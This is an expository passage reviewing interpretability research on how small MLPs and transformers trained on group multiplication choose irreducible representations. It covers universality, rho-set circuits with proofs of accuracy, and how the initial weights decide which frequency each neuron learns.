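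Dimension is a somewhat better predictor of the order in which networks learn irreps. On S_5, the sign irrep consistently came first. In the main network, it appeared in the logits around epoch 250, while the standard irrep appeared around epoch 50,000. The pattern did not always hold on A_5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, which has non-trivial irreps of dimensions 3, 3, 4 and 5. Two of the four MLPs trained on A_5 learned the four-dimensional irrep before either three-dimensional one, and another learned the five-dimensional irrep first.

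The irreps we find can also depend on when training stops. In one S_5 run, the test loss fell in two stages, the second after the network had added a five-dimensional irrep at around epoch 100,000. Chughtai and colleagues also found that varying the number of hidden neurons from 32 to 256 had no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned, except that some small networks lost the sign irrep late in training as they gained a higher-dimensional one.

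Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, offer an explanation for the weak effect of dimension. They study two-layer networks that multiply a sequence of L group elements and start from extremely small weights. In their theory, such a network learns one irrep at a time, in the order of a score. For one-hot inputs and an irrep of dimension d with real entries, the score is

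$$d^{-(L-1)/2}$$

For two elements, this gives 1 for the sign irrep, 0.50 for a four-dimensional irrep, 0.45 for a five-dimensional one and 0.41 for the six-dimensional one. The sign irrep is far ahead, as in the experiments, but the four-dimensional score is only 12% higher than the five-dimensional one. With a sequence of ten elements, it would be 2.7 times as high as the five-dimensional score. Marchetti and colleagues conclude that there is a preference for small irreps but that it is hard to detect with two inputs. Their theory assumes a squared-error loss and training on all possible inputs, so it applies only loosely to the 2023 networks.

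*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* finds that larger irreps end up with more of the neurons in wide networks with squaring neurons, trained on the permutations of four objects. It attributes this to those irreps' larger share of the random initial weights. The two findings are compatible, despite appearing to show opposite tendencies, because an irrep can be learned first and still end up with few neurons. In the main S_5 network, the sign irrep was learned long before the standard irrep but has seven neurons to the standard irrep's 119.

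### Seven groups and two architectures

Chughtai and colleagues also trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination of architecture and group, or 56 runs in all. Besides C_113, S_5 and A_5, they used C_118, S_6 (the 720 permutations of six objects), and the dihedral groups D_59 and D_61. The dihedral group D_n consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular n-sided polygon. When n is odd, as it is here, the non-trivial irreps are a sign irrep, which is +1 for rotations and −1 for reflections, and two-dimensional irreps that have frequencies like those of a cyclic group.

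The table shows how many key irreps the networks had.

| Group | Elements | Non-trivial irreps | Key irreps in the four MLPs | Key irreps in the four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_113 | 113 | 56 | 13, 11, 15, 10 | 3, 4, 4, 3 |
| C_118 | 118 | 59 | 12, 12, 11, 12 | 5, 4, 4, 3 |
| D_59 | 118 | 30 | 12, 10, 11, 9 | 4, 3, 3, 5 |
| D_61 | 122 | 31 | 12, 15, 11, 11 | 9, 4, 4, 3 |
| S_5 | 120 | 6 | 4, 2, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
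| S_6 | 720 | 10 | 4, 3, 5, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| A_5 | 60 | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 3, 1 |

No transformer had more key irreps than any MLP trained on the same group, even though the transformers had more parameters. The transformer with nine key irreps on D_61 and the one with three on A_5 were the only runs whose test loss stayed above 0.01, so they may not have finished learning.

The particular irreps vary too. The four C_113 MLPs used 37 different frequencies in total, close to the 35 expected if each network's frequencies were random, and no frequency appeared in all four. All eight networks trained on S_6 used only irreps of dimension 1 or 5, although the group also has irreps of dimensions 9, 10 and 16. Each of the four MLPs learned more than one of the four five-dimensional irreps, while each transformer learned the same single one, which Chughtai and colleagues label "5d-b". Two of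 the eight networks did not use the sign irrep.

The MLPs probably learned fewer frequencies independently than their counts suggest. Chughtai and colleagues treat an irrep as key if its character's correlation with the logits is above 0.005, a low threshold. One C_113 MLP's key frequencies are listed as 7, 22, 25, 24, 36 and 30, followed by 14, 41, 44, 48 and 50. The last five are the doubles of the first five, modulo 113 and counting k and 113 − k as the same. Across the four C_113 MLPs, 27 of the 49 key frequencies are the double of another key frequency in the same network, compared with about 10 for random sets of the same sizes.

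ReLU may be responsible, because it cuts off the negative half of a wave, which adds a weaker wave at twice the frequency. None of the C_113 transformers has both a frequency and its double. The 100,000 runs modulo 91 had the opposite pattern, and a stricter threshold for counting frequencies could explain the difference.

The networks concentrated on a few irreps for all seven groups. For each group and architecture, the key irreps accounted for at least 93% of the embedding and output matrices on average. Removing them from the neurons raised the training loss above 5 in every run.

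In the reverse test, Chughtai and colleagues kept only the ρ(ab) part of the key irreps and removed everything else from the neurons. This reduced the loss for the MLPs on S_5, S_6 and A_5, as expected if those networks rely only on the algorithm, but increased it in most of the cyclic runs. The worst case was a C_118 transformer whose key irreps were frequencies 17 and 29 and the sign irrep. Its loss rose from 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1, so it must depend on something outside the ρ(ab) part of those irreps.

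### Weak but not strong universality

Chughtai and colleagues introduced the distinction between strong and weak universality. Strong universality would require similarly trained networks to learn the same features and circuits, while weak universality allows each network's choice to be somewhat arbitrary. In their experiments, the features are irreps and the circuits are the weights that manipulate them. They regard their results as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, and conclude that studying a single network is not enough to understand how networks in general solve a task.

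A single counterexample can refute strong universality, even from a small number of runs, and the four S_5 transformers provide one. All four learned the sign irrep, but two combined it with the standard irrep and two with the standard irrep times the sign. This is stronger evidence than the varying frequencies in C_113, which could be attributed to networks labeling the numbers differently. Relabeling can't explain the differences between the S_5 transformers, because every automorphism of S_5 leaves all the characters unchanged.

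The four runs on each of the other six groups show that the outcome varies, but they are too few to estimate how often networks learn each irrep. An irrep that half of all networks learn would be missing from all four runs one time in 16. The six-dimensional irrep of S_5 never appeared in 50 runs, so we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of such networks learn it. This bound applies to one group, one architecture and one training recipe. "Arbitrary" also seems too strong a word for the choice of irreps, at least on S_5, where some irreps are common and one is rare or absent.

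The 56 runs are good evidence for weak universality if the common principle is that these networks rely on a small number of irreps. They are weaker evidence if the principle is the three-step algorithm, because the tests that Chughtai and colleagues ran on all 56 can't show how the neurons compute ρ(ab).

Chughtai and colleagues still see promise in the idea of a periodic table. They found only two of the six possible circuits in their main S_5 network and had to study many more networks to find others (five of the six turned up in the 50 runs). They suggest that researchers could build such a table for real tasks by reverse-engineering many models, and propose starting with MultiBERTs, a published set of language models trained from different seeds. But for a finite group, researchers can work out the whole table mathematically in advance, including the circuit that no network learned.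 Nobody has a list like that for language or images, so researchers couldn't tell whether their table was complete.

Even for groups, no theory predicts which irreducible representations (irreps) a network will use. One open problem in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, is to derive the probability that a network with one hidden layer uses each set of irreps, given its width and the strength of weight decay. Levine names the 2023 results as the data such a theorem would have to explain.

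## Why some representations are learned more often than others

In the 50 runs on S_5, networks learned the standard irrep more often than the standard irrep times the sign, although both have the same dimension. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference to the number of neurons each irrep needs. The paper's account combines the irrep matrices of Chughtai and colleagues with the coset neurons of Stander and colleagues, whose input weights have the same value for every element of a coset.

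### Vectors that an irrep only shuffles

Subtracting 1/5 from every entry of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives the vector v₁ = (4/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5). The other four vectors with a single 1 and four zeros give v₂ to v₅ in the same way. These five vectors lie in the four-dimensional space on which the standard irrep of S_5 acts, and they are evenly spread, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron but in four dimensions. The matrices of the standard irrep only shuffle these five vectors, though they turn most vectors in new directions. If a permutation g moves object j to position g(j), its matrix sends v_j to v_{g(j)}.

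Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for a finite set of vectors that an irrep ρ shuffles in this way. They found such sets by clustering the weights of trained networks. The vectors were the four corners of a tetrahedron in a network trained on S_4 and the twelve corners of an icosahedron in one trained on A_5.

### The circuit

Let x and y be the two inputs, z a possible answer, B a ρ-set and q one fixed vector. The circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors u and v from B, including pairs in which u and v are the same:

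$$\text{score}(z)=-\sum_{u,v\in B}u^{\top}\rho(z)\,v\;\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[u^{\top}\rho(x)\,q-q^{\top}\rho(y)\,v\right]$$

For a given neuron, each of the three products is a single number that depends on one group element. The network can therefore store them as three lists of ordinary weights, one each for the left input, the right input and the output.

The formula becomes simpler if we relabel the vectors. Let u′ = ρ(x⁻¹)u and v′ = ρ(y)v. Because ρ only shuffles B, u′ and v′ run over all the same pairs as u and v, in a different order. In coordinates where the matrices preserve lengths, the transpose of ρ(x) is ρ(x⁻¹), so x and y drop out of the ReLU:

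$$\text{score}(z)=-\sum_{u',v'\in B}u'^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,v'\;\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[q^{\top}(u'-v')\right]$$

The score now depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Every pair of inputs gives the same list of scores, assigned to different answers, so the logit gap is the same for every pair.

For the standard irrep, we can also see why the right answer wins. Write g for x⁻¹zy⁻¹ and q_j for the inner product of q and v_j. Two of the five vectors have an inner product of 4/5 if they are the same and −1/5 otherwise, and the sum reduces to

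$$\text{score}(z)=\text{constant}-\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[q_{g(j)}-q_j\right]$$

If the five objects sit on a line at positions q₁ to q₅, the sum is the total distance that g moves objects to the right. The identity moves nothing, and if the positions all differ, every other permutation moves at least one object to the right. With positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the closest wrong answers swap two neighbours and score 1 less than the right answer, while the one that reverses the whole line scores 6 less.

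The neuron for v_i and v_j compares the position that x sends to i with the position to which y sends j. If the two are the same, then xy (with y carried out first) sends j to i, and the neuron is inactive. When it is active, it lowers the scores of all answers that send j to i and slightly raises the rest. The permutations that send j to i form a coset, so this is the kind of behaviour that Stander and colleagues describe.

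The circuit thus finds the product with 25 neurons, instead of the 256 that entry-by-entry matrix multiplication would take.

The logits of a perfect circuit of this kind don't match the standard character, which gives all ten single swaps the same score. The character explains only 53% of the variance in the circuit's scores when the positions are evenly spaced, and at most 57% with any other spacing. Some of the variance that characters failed to explain in the 2023 networks may therefore come from the algorithm rather than noise. In the main S_5 network from that study, however, the character explains at least 79% of whatever the standard irrep contributes to the logits, which is too much for one exact circuit built on these five vectors. That network must combine several circuits or depart from the pattern.

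The sign irrep needs a smaller circuit. If s and t are the signs of x and y, then st = 1 − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s), so a network with an output bias to provide the 1 can compute st with two neurons.

### How the account combines the two earlier ones

The input weights of a neuron in this circuit have the form f(g) = qᵀρ(g)v, where v belongs to a ρ-set and some elements besides the identity leave v in place. This function has both properties that the earlier studies reported. It is confined to one irrep because it is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g). It is also constant on the cosets of the stabiliser of v, the subgroup of elements h that leave v in place, because ρ(gh)v = ρ(g)v for every such h.

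Neither property is enough by itself. The standard character is confined to one irrep, but it isn't constant on cosets because it reaches its maximum only at the identity. The function that is 1 when a permutation leaves the fifth object in place and 0 otherwise is constant on cosets, but it mixes the standard irrep with the trivial one.

Together, the two properties nearly force the form above. A function confined to ρ can be written as f(g) = tr(ρ(g)A) for some matrix A. If f is constant on the cosets gH of a subgroup H, then averaging it over H changes nothing. The average replaces A by PA, where P projects onto the vectors that H leaves in place. If those vectors form a single line through a unit vector v, then P = vvᵀ and

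$$f(g)=\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\rho(g)\,vv^{\top}A\right)=q^{\top}\rho(g)\,v,\qquad q=A^{\top}v$$

The images of v under the group form the ρ-set.

Wu and colleagues state this result without the condition about a single line, but the condition is necessary. A subgroup that contains only the identity and one swap fixes every vector in a three-dimensional subspace of the standard irrep, so a function constant on its cosets can be a sum of three such terms. The omission matters little for S_5, because the condition holds for the subgroups that give its smallest ρ-sets, and the matrices that Wu and colleagues recovered from trained neurons were close to the one-term form.

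The equivalence concerns one list of input weights at a time. Wu and colleagues extend the earlier findings by describing which output weights go with which input weights, and which pairs of vectors the neurons have to cover.

### What each irrep costs

A complete circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors in its ρ-set, so a set of n vectors needs n² neurons. The standard irrep's set has five vectors, v₁ to v₅, and needs 25 neurons. When the irrep is multiplied by the sign, odd permutations negate the vectors as well as permute them, so the set must also contain −v₁ to −v₅, and its ten vectors need 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues offer this fourfold difference as the reason networks learn the standard irrep more often than its product with the sign.

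The same count gives a prediction for every irrep of S_5. The size of a ρ-set is the number of cosets of its stabiliser, so the smallest set comes from the largest suitable subgroup. The sizes come from a table by Stander and colleagues, which lists the subgroups of S_5 and, for each one, the irreps that appear in functions that are constant on its cosets.

| Irrep | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for a complete circuit | How often the 50 networks learned it |
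|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 2 | 2 (special circuit) | most often |
| standard | 5 | 25 | most often |
| first five-dimensional | 6 | 36 | less often |
| second five-dimensional | 10 | 100 | less often |
| standard times sign | 10 | 100 | less often |
| six-dimensional | 20 | 400 | never |

The appendix of Wu and colleagues' paper gives the same sizes except for the second five-dimensional irrep, where it lists 12. This looks like a slip, because the stabiliser listed there has 12 elements and therefore ten cosets, one for each pair of objects, and another table in the same appendix gives ten. The difference matters because a set of 12 would need 144 neurons, and the networks had only 128.

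The table fits the 50 runs well at its extremes but badly in the middle. The two irreps that need the fewest neurons were the most common, and the one whose complete circuit would need three times the available neurons never appeared. The first five-dimensional irrep needs 36 neurons, close to the standard irrep's 25, so networks should learn it much more often than the two irreps that need 100, but Chughtai and colleagues report about equal rates for all three. Wu and colleagues say that the learning frequencies follow the same order as the set sizes. That may hold for the exact counts, but the reported rates are too close together to support it.

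Networks don't always use the smallest set, either. Stander and colleagues found neurons that were constant on the cosets of D_10, the group of ten symmetries of a pentagon. Depending on the run, these neurons belonged to one or the other of the two five-dimensional irreps. In the first irrep, the vector that D_10 fixes has six images, which is the smallest set. In the second, it has 12 images, although the smallest set has 10.

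Limited width can't fully explain the preference, because varying the width between 32 and 256 neurons made little difference to which irreps networks learned in the 2023 experiments. A network with 128 neurons has just enough room for one 100-neuron circuit, a standard circuit and a sign circuit, which take 127 neurons in total. At 32 neurons, only the standard and sign circuits fit completely. Either many networks use incomplete circuits, or small circuits have some other advantage in training, such as needing fewer neurons to align.

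### Three other groups

The 2023 runs on other groups provide further tests of the neuron count, though with only four MLPs per group.

Results on the group A_5 support the idea that networks first learn the irreps that need the fewest neurons. Each of its two three-dimensional irreps needs 12 vectors, the corners of an icosahedron, and 144 neurons. The four-dimensional irrep needs five vectors and 25 neurons, and the five-dimensional one needs six vectors and 36 neurons. If dimension alone decided the order, the three-dimensional irreps would come first. If the number of neurons decides it, one of the two larger irreps should come first, and this happened in three of the four MLPs.

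S_6 is evidence against it. Two of the four five-dimensional irreps of S_6 have sets of six vectors. The other two are the same irreps times the sign, and they need 12 vectors, or 144 neurons. One of the nine-dimensional irreps is cheaper than those two. Its smallest set has ten vectors, one for each way of splitting six objects into two groups of three, and so costs 100 neurons. Yet none of the MLPs learned it, while at least three of the four learned one of the 144-neuron irreps, since their numbers of key irreps leave no other possibility. Here the smaller dimension seems to have mattered more than the smaller set. (The threshold for a key irrep was low, so some of these may be traces rather than working circuits.)

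Networks trained on dihedral groups can work without complete circuits. In D_59, the smallest set for every two-dimensional irrep has 59 vectors, the corners of a regular polygon, and a complete circuit would need 3,481 neurons. The four MLPs had nine to 12 key irreps each, with a total of 128 neurons, so they can have covered only a tiny fraction of the pairs of vectors. Because a complete circuit would need the same number of neurons for each of these irreps, the neuron count also doesn't explain why a network would learn one rather than another.

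The number of neurons needed to implement an irrep therefore seems to influence which irreps a network learns, as does the irrep's dimension. The neuron count may also be a proxy for some aspect of training that researchers haven't identified.

### Proving accuracy on 100 seeds

To find out how many networks contain the complete circuit, Wu and colleagues trained 100 MLPs on S_5 from different initial weights, each with 128 neurons, for 25,000 epochs. They tested their account by using it to prove how accurate each network is.

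The obvious way to establish a network's accuracy is to run it on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. This takes no understanding of the network. A correct description of the mechanism should make a shorter check possible, and Wu and colleagues wrote a program to carry one out:

1. It takes the network's weights and a label for each neuron that gives its irrep and its place in a ρ-set.
2. From these, it builds an idealised network that contains exact circuits. Since the idealised scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, running one pair of inputs reveals the logit gap for all of them.
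3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can stray from the idealised ones.
4. Wherever the gap exceeds that limit, the real network must give the right answer. The share of such pairs is a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy.

Wrong labels make the idealised network a poor match, which weakens the bound but can't produce a false guarantee. Not counting the time needed to find the labels, the program took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

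The average true accuracy was 100%, but the bounds split into two groups. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that a different 45 did not fit their account. The average bound was essentially zero for those 45 and 91.7% for the other 55.

The poorly fitting networks departed from the circuit in one or both of two ways:

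- The vector q varied from neuron to neuron. Relabelling the vectors then no longer removes x and y from the ReLU, so the scores depend on more than x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The networks with more variation in q tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that they had settled into a worse solution by chance.
- Neurons for some of the pairs were missing from the double sum. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms, much as the evenly spread phases in modular addition approximate an average over the whole circle.

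All 100 networks had the same training set, so the choice of training pairs can't explain why some learned complete circuits and others didn't. Every network had neurons confined to one irrep and constant on cosets, the two properties that the earlier studies had reported. The seed therefore affects how complete and how regular a circuit is, as well as which irreps the network uses. Two networks with the same list of key irreps can differ in whether their scores follow the simple formula.

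The evidence is strong for the networks that do fit the account. Replacing all their weights with the idealised ones lowered the loss in every case, so the parts that the account leaves out were raising the loss. A failed proof is weaker evidence. The program derived no useful bound for any of the 100 networks from the coset account of Stander and colleagues, but Wu and colleagues caution that their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. The labelling is also delicate. They ran the clustering several times on each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound.

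On S_4, 48% of networks did not fit, and on A_5, 78% did not. Missing pairs were much more common on both groups than on S_5. Wu and colleagues found that this failure is generally more frequent when the ρ-sets are large compared with the group. For A_5, they doubled the width to 256 neurons and greatly reduced the weight decay, hoping that more networks would complete their circuits. They saw no significant effect, which is another sign that having the capacity for a complete circuit doesn't lead a network to form one.

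### Two groups with the same characters

In a small 2026 experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, Brook tested the accounts on groups they were not designed for. The experiment compared the dihedral group D_52, which has 104 elements, with the dicyclic group of the same size. The two groups have the same character table, with four irreps of dimension 1 and 25 of dimension 2, so no measurement based on characters can distinguish them. But their subgroups are very different, with 53 two-element subgroups in the dihedral group and one in the dicyclic group.

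The two groups also have different kinds of irreps. All 25 two-dimensional irreps of the dihedral group can be written with real numbers, but 13 of the dicyclic group's 25 are quaternionic, so a network with real weights needs 4×4 matrices to represent them. A network must learn at least one of these 13, because every other irrep assigns the identity matrix to the dicyclic group's only non-identity element that is its own inverse. With only those other irreps, the network couldn't distinguish an answer from the same answer multiplied by that element.

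Brook trained one-layer transformers on 40% of the pairs, using 138 seeds that each set both the initial weights and the training split. On the dihedral group, 129 networks generalised, after a median of 18,500 epochs. On the dicyclic group, 112 generalised, after a median of 37,700 epochs, and 17 of the 26 that failed only memorised the training data. For seeds where the networks for both groups generalised, the networks kept only about four or five of the 29 irreps. The quaternionic irreps were usually the last to form, a median of about 10,500 epochs after the real ones.

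ρ-sets suggest why the dicyclic group might be harder. For 12 of the 13 quaternionic irreps, only the identity leaves any non-zero vector in place, so the smallest set has 104 vectors, compared with 52 for the dihedral irreps with the same characters. It also follows that a neuron confined to one of these 12 irreps can't be constant on the cosets of any subgroup larger than the identity alone. The coset account can't describe such a neuron, and the equivalence with cosets breaks down. But complete circuits would take thousands of neurons in either group, so the comparison gives at most a hint of the relative difficulty. In a preliminary test on networks four times as wide, with four seeds for each group, the difference in speed disappeared.

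Brook also tested whether the networks carried information about cosets beyond what their main irreps provide. A simple classifier that identified the coset containing the product xy did no better than one given only those irreps. Brook concludes that this rules out an advantage for the coset account. That conclusion is too strong, because the test covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide, while the coset neurons found in S_5 mostly involve subgroups that aren't normal. Apart from the whole group and the identity alone, the only normal subgroup of S_5 consists of the even permutations, so the same test there would detect only the sign.

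In a third measurement, the full irrep matrices accounted for slightly more of the variance in the logits than the characters alone did. The extra share was larger for the dihedral group (6.3%) than for the dicyclic group (3.8%). Brook had expected the opposite and could not explain the result. All three findings also appeared in MLPs trained from 31 seeds per group, except that every dicyclic network eventually generalised.

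The experiment covers only one pair of groups and measures only correlations. It also doesn't report how often networks learned each irrep, so it can't directly test whether the neuron count affects that frequency. A better test would compare two irreps of the same group that have equal dimensions but different smallest sets of neurons. It would use enough seeds to measure how often each is learned, and several network widths to separate the effect of how many neurons an irrep needs from the effect of how many the network has. The two five-dimensional irreps of S_5 are an obvious choice, because their smallest sets have 36 and 100 neurons.

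## How the initial weights decide which frequency a neuron learns

Networks may learn some irreps of S_5 more often than others partly because irreps need different numbers of neurons. But for addition modulo a prime, every frequency needs the same number, so if one run learns frequency 14 and another learns 40, the difference must come from the random draws at the start. He and colleagues traced it to individual neurons. Each neuron's initial weights contain every frequency, and each frequency grows at its own speed until one dominates.

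### Every frequency is there at the start

In the network that He and colleagues analyse, a neuron has p input weights, one for each number, which it uses for both a and b. It also has p output weights, one for each possible answer. Any list of p numbers is the sum of a constant and waves of all the frequencies, so we can write a neuron's input weights θ and output weights ξ as

$$\theta(x)=\text{constant}+\sum_k\alpha_k\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi kx}{p}+\phi_k\right),\qquad \xi(c)=\text{constant}+\sum_k\beta_k\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi kc}{p}+\psi_k\right)$$

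Here α and β are magnitudes, φ is the input phase, and ψ is the output phase. With random weights, no magnitude is exactly zero. In a trained neuron, the output phase is twice the input phase, so the mismatch D = 2φ − ψ measures how far a frequency is from its final alignment. Only the size of D matters, so we can treat it as an angle between 0° and 180°.

While the weights are small, all the logits are close to zero and the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. In this state, reducing the loss amounts to raising the right answer's logit above the average logit. For a neuron that squares its input, this advantage, added up over all p² pairs of inputs, comes to

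$$\frac{p^2}{2}\sum_k\alpha_k^2\,\beta_k\cos D_k$$

The sum has no terms that mix two frequencies, because products of different waves cancel over the full table. Nor does it have terms that mix two neurons. Each frequency in each neuron therefore grows as if the others weren't there. For gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the growth equations for each frequency are

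$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}=-p\left(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

(The main text of the paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the derivation in its appendix gives a plus.)

Under the first two equations, larger magnitudes grow faster. A frequency's magnitudes grow fastest when its mismatch is zero, and they shrink when the mismatch is more than 90°. The third equation steadily reduces the mismatch, and does so faster when the magnitudes are large. A frequency that starts with a large mismatch will therefore grow eventually, but it may start too late for the neuron to learn it.

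### An example with two frequencies

Addition modulo 5 has only two frequencies. Suppose all four magnitudes in a neuron start at the same small value κ, and the mismatch is 20° for frequency 1 and 110° for frequency 2. The table shows the solution to the growth equations, with time in units of 1/(pκ) and the output magnitude β as a multiple of its starting value.

| Time | Frequency 1: magnitude | Frequency 1: mismatch | Frequency 2: magnitude | Frequency 2: mismatch |
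|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20° | 1 | 110° |
| 0.37 | 2 | 1.4° | 1.2 | 23° |
| 0.53 | 5 | under 0.1° | 1.7 | 6.5° |
| 0.58 | 10 | under 0.1° | 2.0 | 3.8° |
| 0.62 | 50 | under 0.1° | 2.3 | 2.3° |

Frequency 2 first shrinks by about 1%, until its mismatch falls below 90°. By the time frequency 2 has doubled, frequency 1 has grown tenfold. Since a frequency's effect on the logits is proportional to α²β, frequency 1 then has about 140 times the effect of frequency 2.

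According to the equations, the frequency 1 component becomes infinitely large at time 0.63 and the frequency 2 component at time 0.84. This doesn't happen in a real network, because the equations apply only while the logits are close to zero. Smaller initial weights let the leading frequency grow more during this period, which gives it a larger lead.

A larger initial magnitude can make up for a poor alignment. Doubling a frequency's initial α and β halves the time it takes to develop. Frequency 2 would therefore match frequency 1 if its magnitudes started about 34% larger.

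### What the theorem covers

He and colleagues prove a result about which frequency comes to dominate a neuron. It makes these assumptions:

- neurons square their inputs, and the initial weights are very small;
- training is gradient flow on the complete addition table, with one-hot inputs;
- within a neuron, all frequencies start with the same magnitude in both layers, and their phases are independent and uniformly random.

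Under these conditions, the frequency with the smallest initial mismatch dominates, with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. This takes time at most of order log p/(pκ). The proof uses the fact that, among frequencies that start with equal magnitudes, one with a smaller initial mismatch always stays at least as large as those with larger mismatches.

The assumption of equal magnitudes is strong. Modulo 23, a neuron has 11 frequencies, and the smallest of 11 random mismatches is 15° on average, while the second smallest is 30°. Solving the equations for these two angles shows that the better-aligned frequency reaches infinity only about 1.5% sooner, when the other has already grown more than 50-fold. The order would reverse if the other frequency started with a magnitude 1.5% larger.

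Ordinary random weights differ by much more than that. If the weights are Gaussian, the largest tenth of the magnitudes are at least 1.8 times the median. In practice, a neuron probably tends to learn a frequency with a fairly small mismatch, and magnitude often decides which one. This is consistent with simulations by He and colleagues that varied both quantities. Frequencies that started with larger magnitudes and smaller mismatches had larger magnitudes after the same amount of training.

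*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, a sequel by the same team, covers the opposite special case. It proves that if all phases are aligned from the start and each frequency has the same magnitude in both layers, the frequency with the largest initial magnitude dominates.

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a criterion that allows both quantities to vary. The frequency that dominates a neuron is the one whose growth would become infinite first if there were no weight decay. Weight decay adds a threshold, so the whole neuron shrinks away if even its fastest frequency is too slow. In their 2,000-neuron networks for addition modulo 113, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were concentrated on one frequency.

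Wang and colleagues also tested how well the simplified growth equations predict which frequency each neuron learns. They trained a network with 50 neurons on the full table modulo 7 and ran the simplified equations from the same initial weights. About half of the neurons settled on a dominant frequency. The equations predicted that frequency correctly for 93% of these neurons, while random guessing among the three available frequencies would be right for a third. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the very small modulus makes prediction easier. With 56 frequencies instead of three, the leading frequencies in a neuron would be nearly tied much more often.

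These results all assume one-hot inputs, which contain every frequency at equal strength. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) found that an input encoding in which some frequencies are stronger can determine the order in which a network learns them.

### Neurons with ReLU

A squared activation makes the equations simple but training unstable. He et al. found that a few neurons with well-aligned initial phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. Their main experiments therefore use ReLU, for which they have no equivalent theorem about competing frequencies.

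ReLU neurons also keep to a single frequency less strictly. In one test modulo 23, a neuron started with only frequency 1. After 30,000 steps, its input weights had acquired small amounts of frequencies 3 and 5, and its output weights small amounts of 2 and 3. (The paper's formal statement restricts the output weights, rather than the input weights, to odd multiples, which seems to swap the two layers by mistake.) The appearance of frequency 2 supports the idea that ReLU caused the many pairs of a frequency and its double in the C_113 networks of Chughtai and colleagues. If so, a network's key frequencies can include some that the initial weights did not select for any neuron.

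### From one neuron to a network

If a network has enough neurons, each with its own random weights, every frequency will dominate in some of them. The 512-neuron network trained by He and colleagues learned all 11 frequencies available modulo 23. Predicting the key frequencies is therefore only interesting when a network keeps just a few of those available.

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* studies such a case. Its networks have an embedding of 128 numbers per symbol and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and they are trained with strong weight decay. All the neurons use the same embedding, so the frequencies compete there too. Each frequency's "signal" is the squared size of its Fourier component in the embedding. The signals are all fairly similar at first, but after training all but three to five are close to zero.

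To measure how much the initial signal matters, the study generated ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks starting from each, with new training pairs and new initial values for the other weights in every run. A frequency's initial signal had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of runs in which it survived, so it accounts for about 72% of the variation in survival rates. These rates are averages over 50 runs, and individual networks with the same initial embedding often kept different frequencies, so the embedding alone doesn't determine the result.

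Because a correlation could have some other cause, the study also changed the signals directly, enlarging or shrinking one frequency in the initial embedding and leaving the others as they were. That frequency survived in nearly every run when it was much stronger than the average of the others, and rarely when it was much weaker.

In another experiment, two randomly chosen frequencies started with strong signals and all the others with almost none. The stronger of the two always survived, and the second survived more often the closer its initial strength was to the first's. But some networks dropped the second frequency and kept one that had started near zero. The study doesn't explain why. In He and colleagues' equations, growth depends on both layers, so the hidden layers' random weights may have helped the weak frequency grow.

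The early change in a frequency's signal also predicts whether the frequency survives. Weight decay makes all signals shrink in the first few steps, but the signals of frequencies that later survive tend to shrink less. A linear classifier using the initial signal and the change at step 4 separated surviving from dying frequencies with 83.8% accuracy.

The 83.8% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, unless the test contained similar numbers of frequencies that survive and frequencies that die out. For example, addition modulo 59 has 29 frequencies. If three to five of them survive, a classifier that always predicts "dies" is right 83% to 90% of the time. Predicting the whole set correctly is also much harder than classifying one frequency. If errors were independent, a classifier with 83.8% accuracy would classify all 29 frequencies correctly in less than 1% of runs.

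Full-batch training is deterministic apart from rounding, so the initial weights and the training pairs determine the final set of frequencies. Under ideal conditions, the growth equations can predict which frequency a single neuron will learn without running the training. When a network keeps only a few frequencies, its initial weights give a useful estimate of how likely each one is to be kept, but they don't reliably predict the whole set.

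Interactions between frequencies are one reason for this. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* removed all but one, two or three frequencies from trained embeddings. The network couldn't solve the task with one frequency, its loss was still high with two, and the loss was close to zero with three. Whether a frequency is worth keeping therefore depends on which others the network has. The paper also modeled how the signals change during training, using a linear differential equation in which each signal's rate of change depends on the others. The equation fit quite well, and in it some pairs of frequencies supported each other's growth while others suppressed it. He and colleagues' equations contain no such interactions because they describe only the first stage of training, before the network's outputs affect the gradient.

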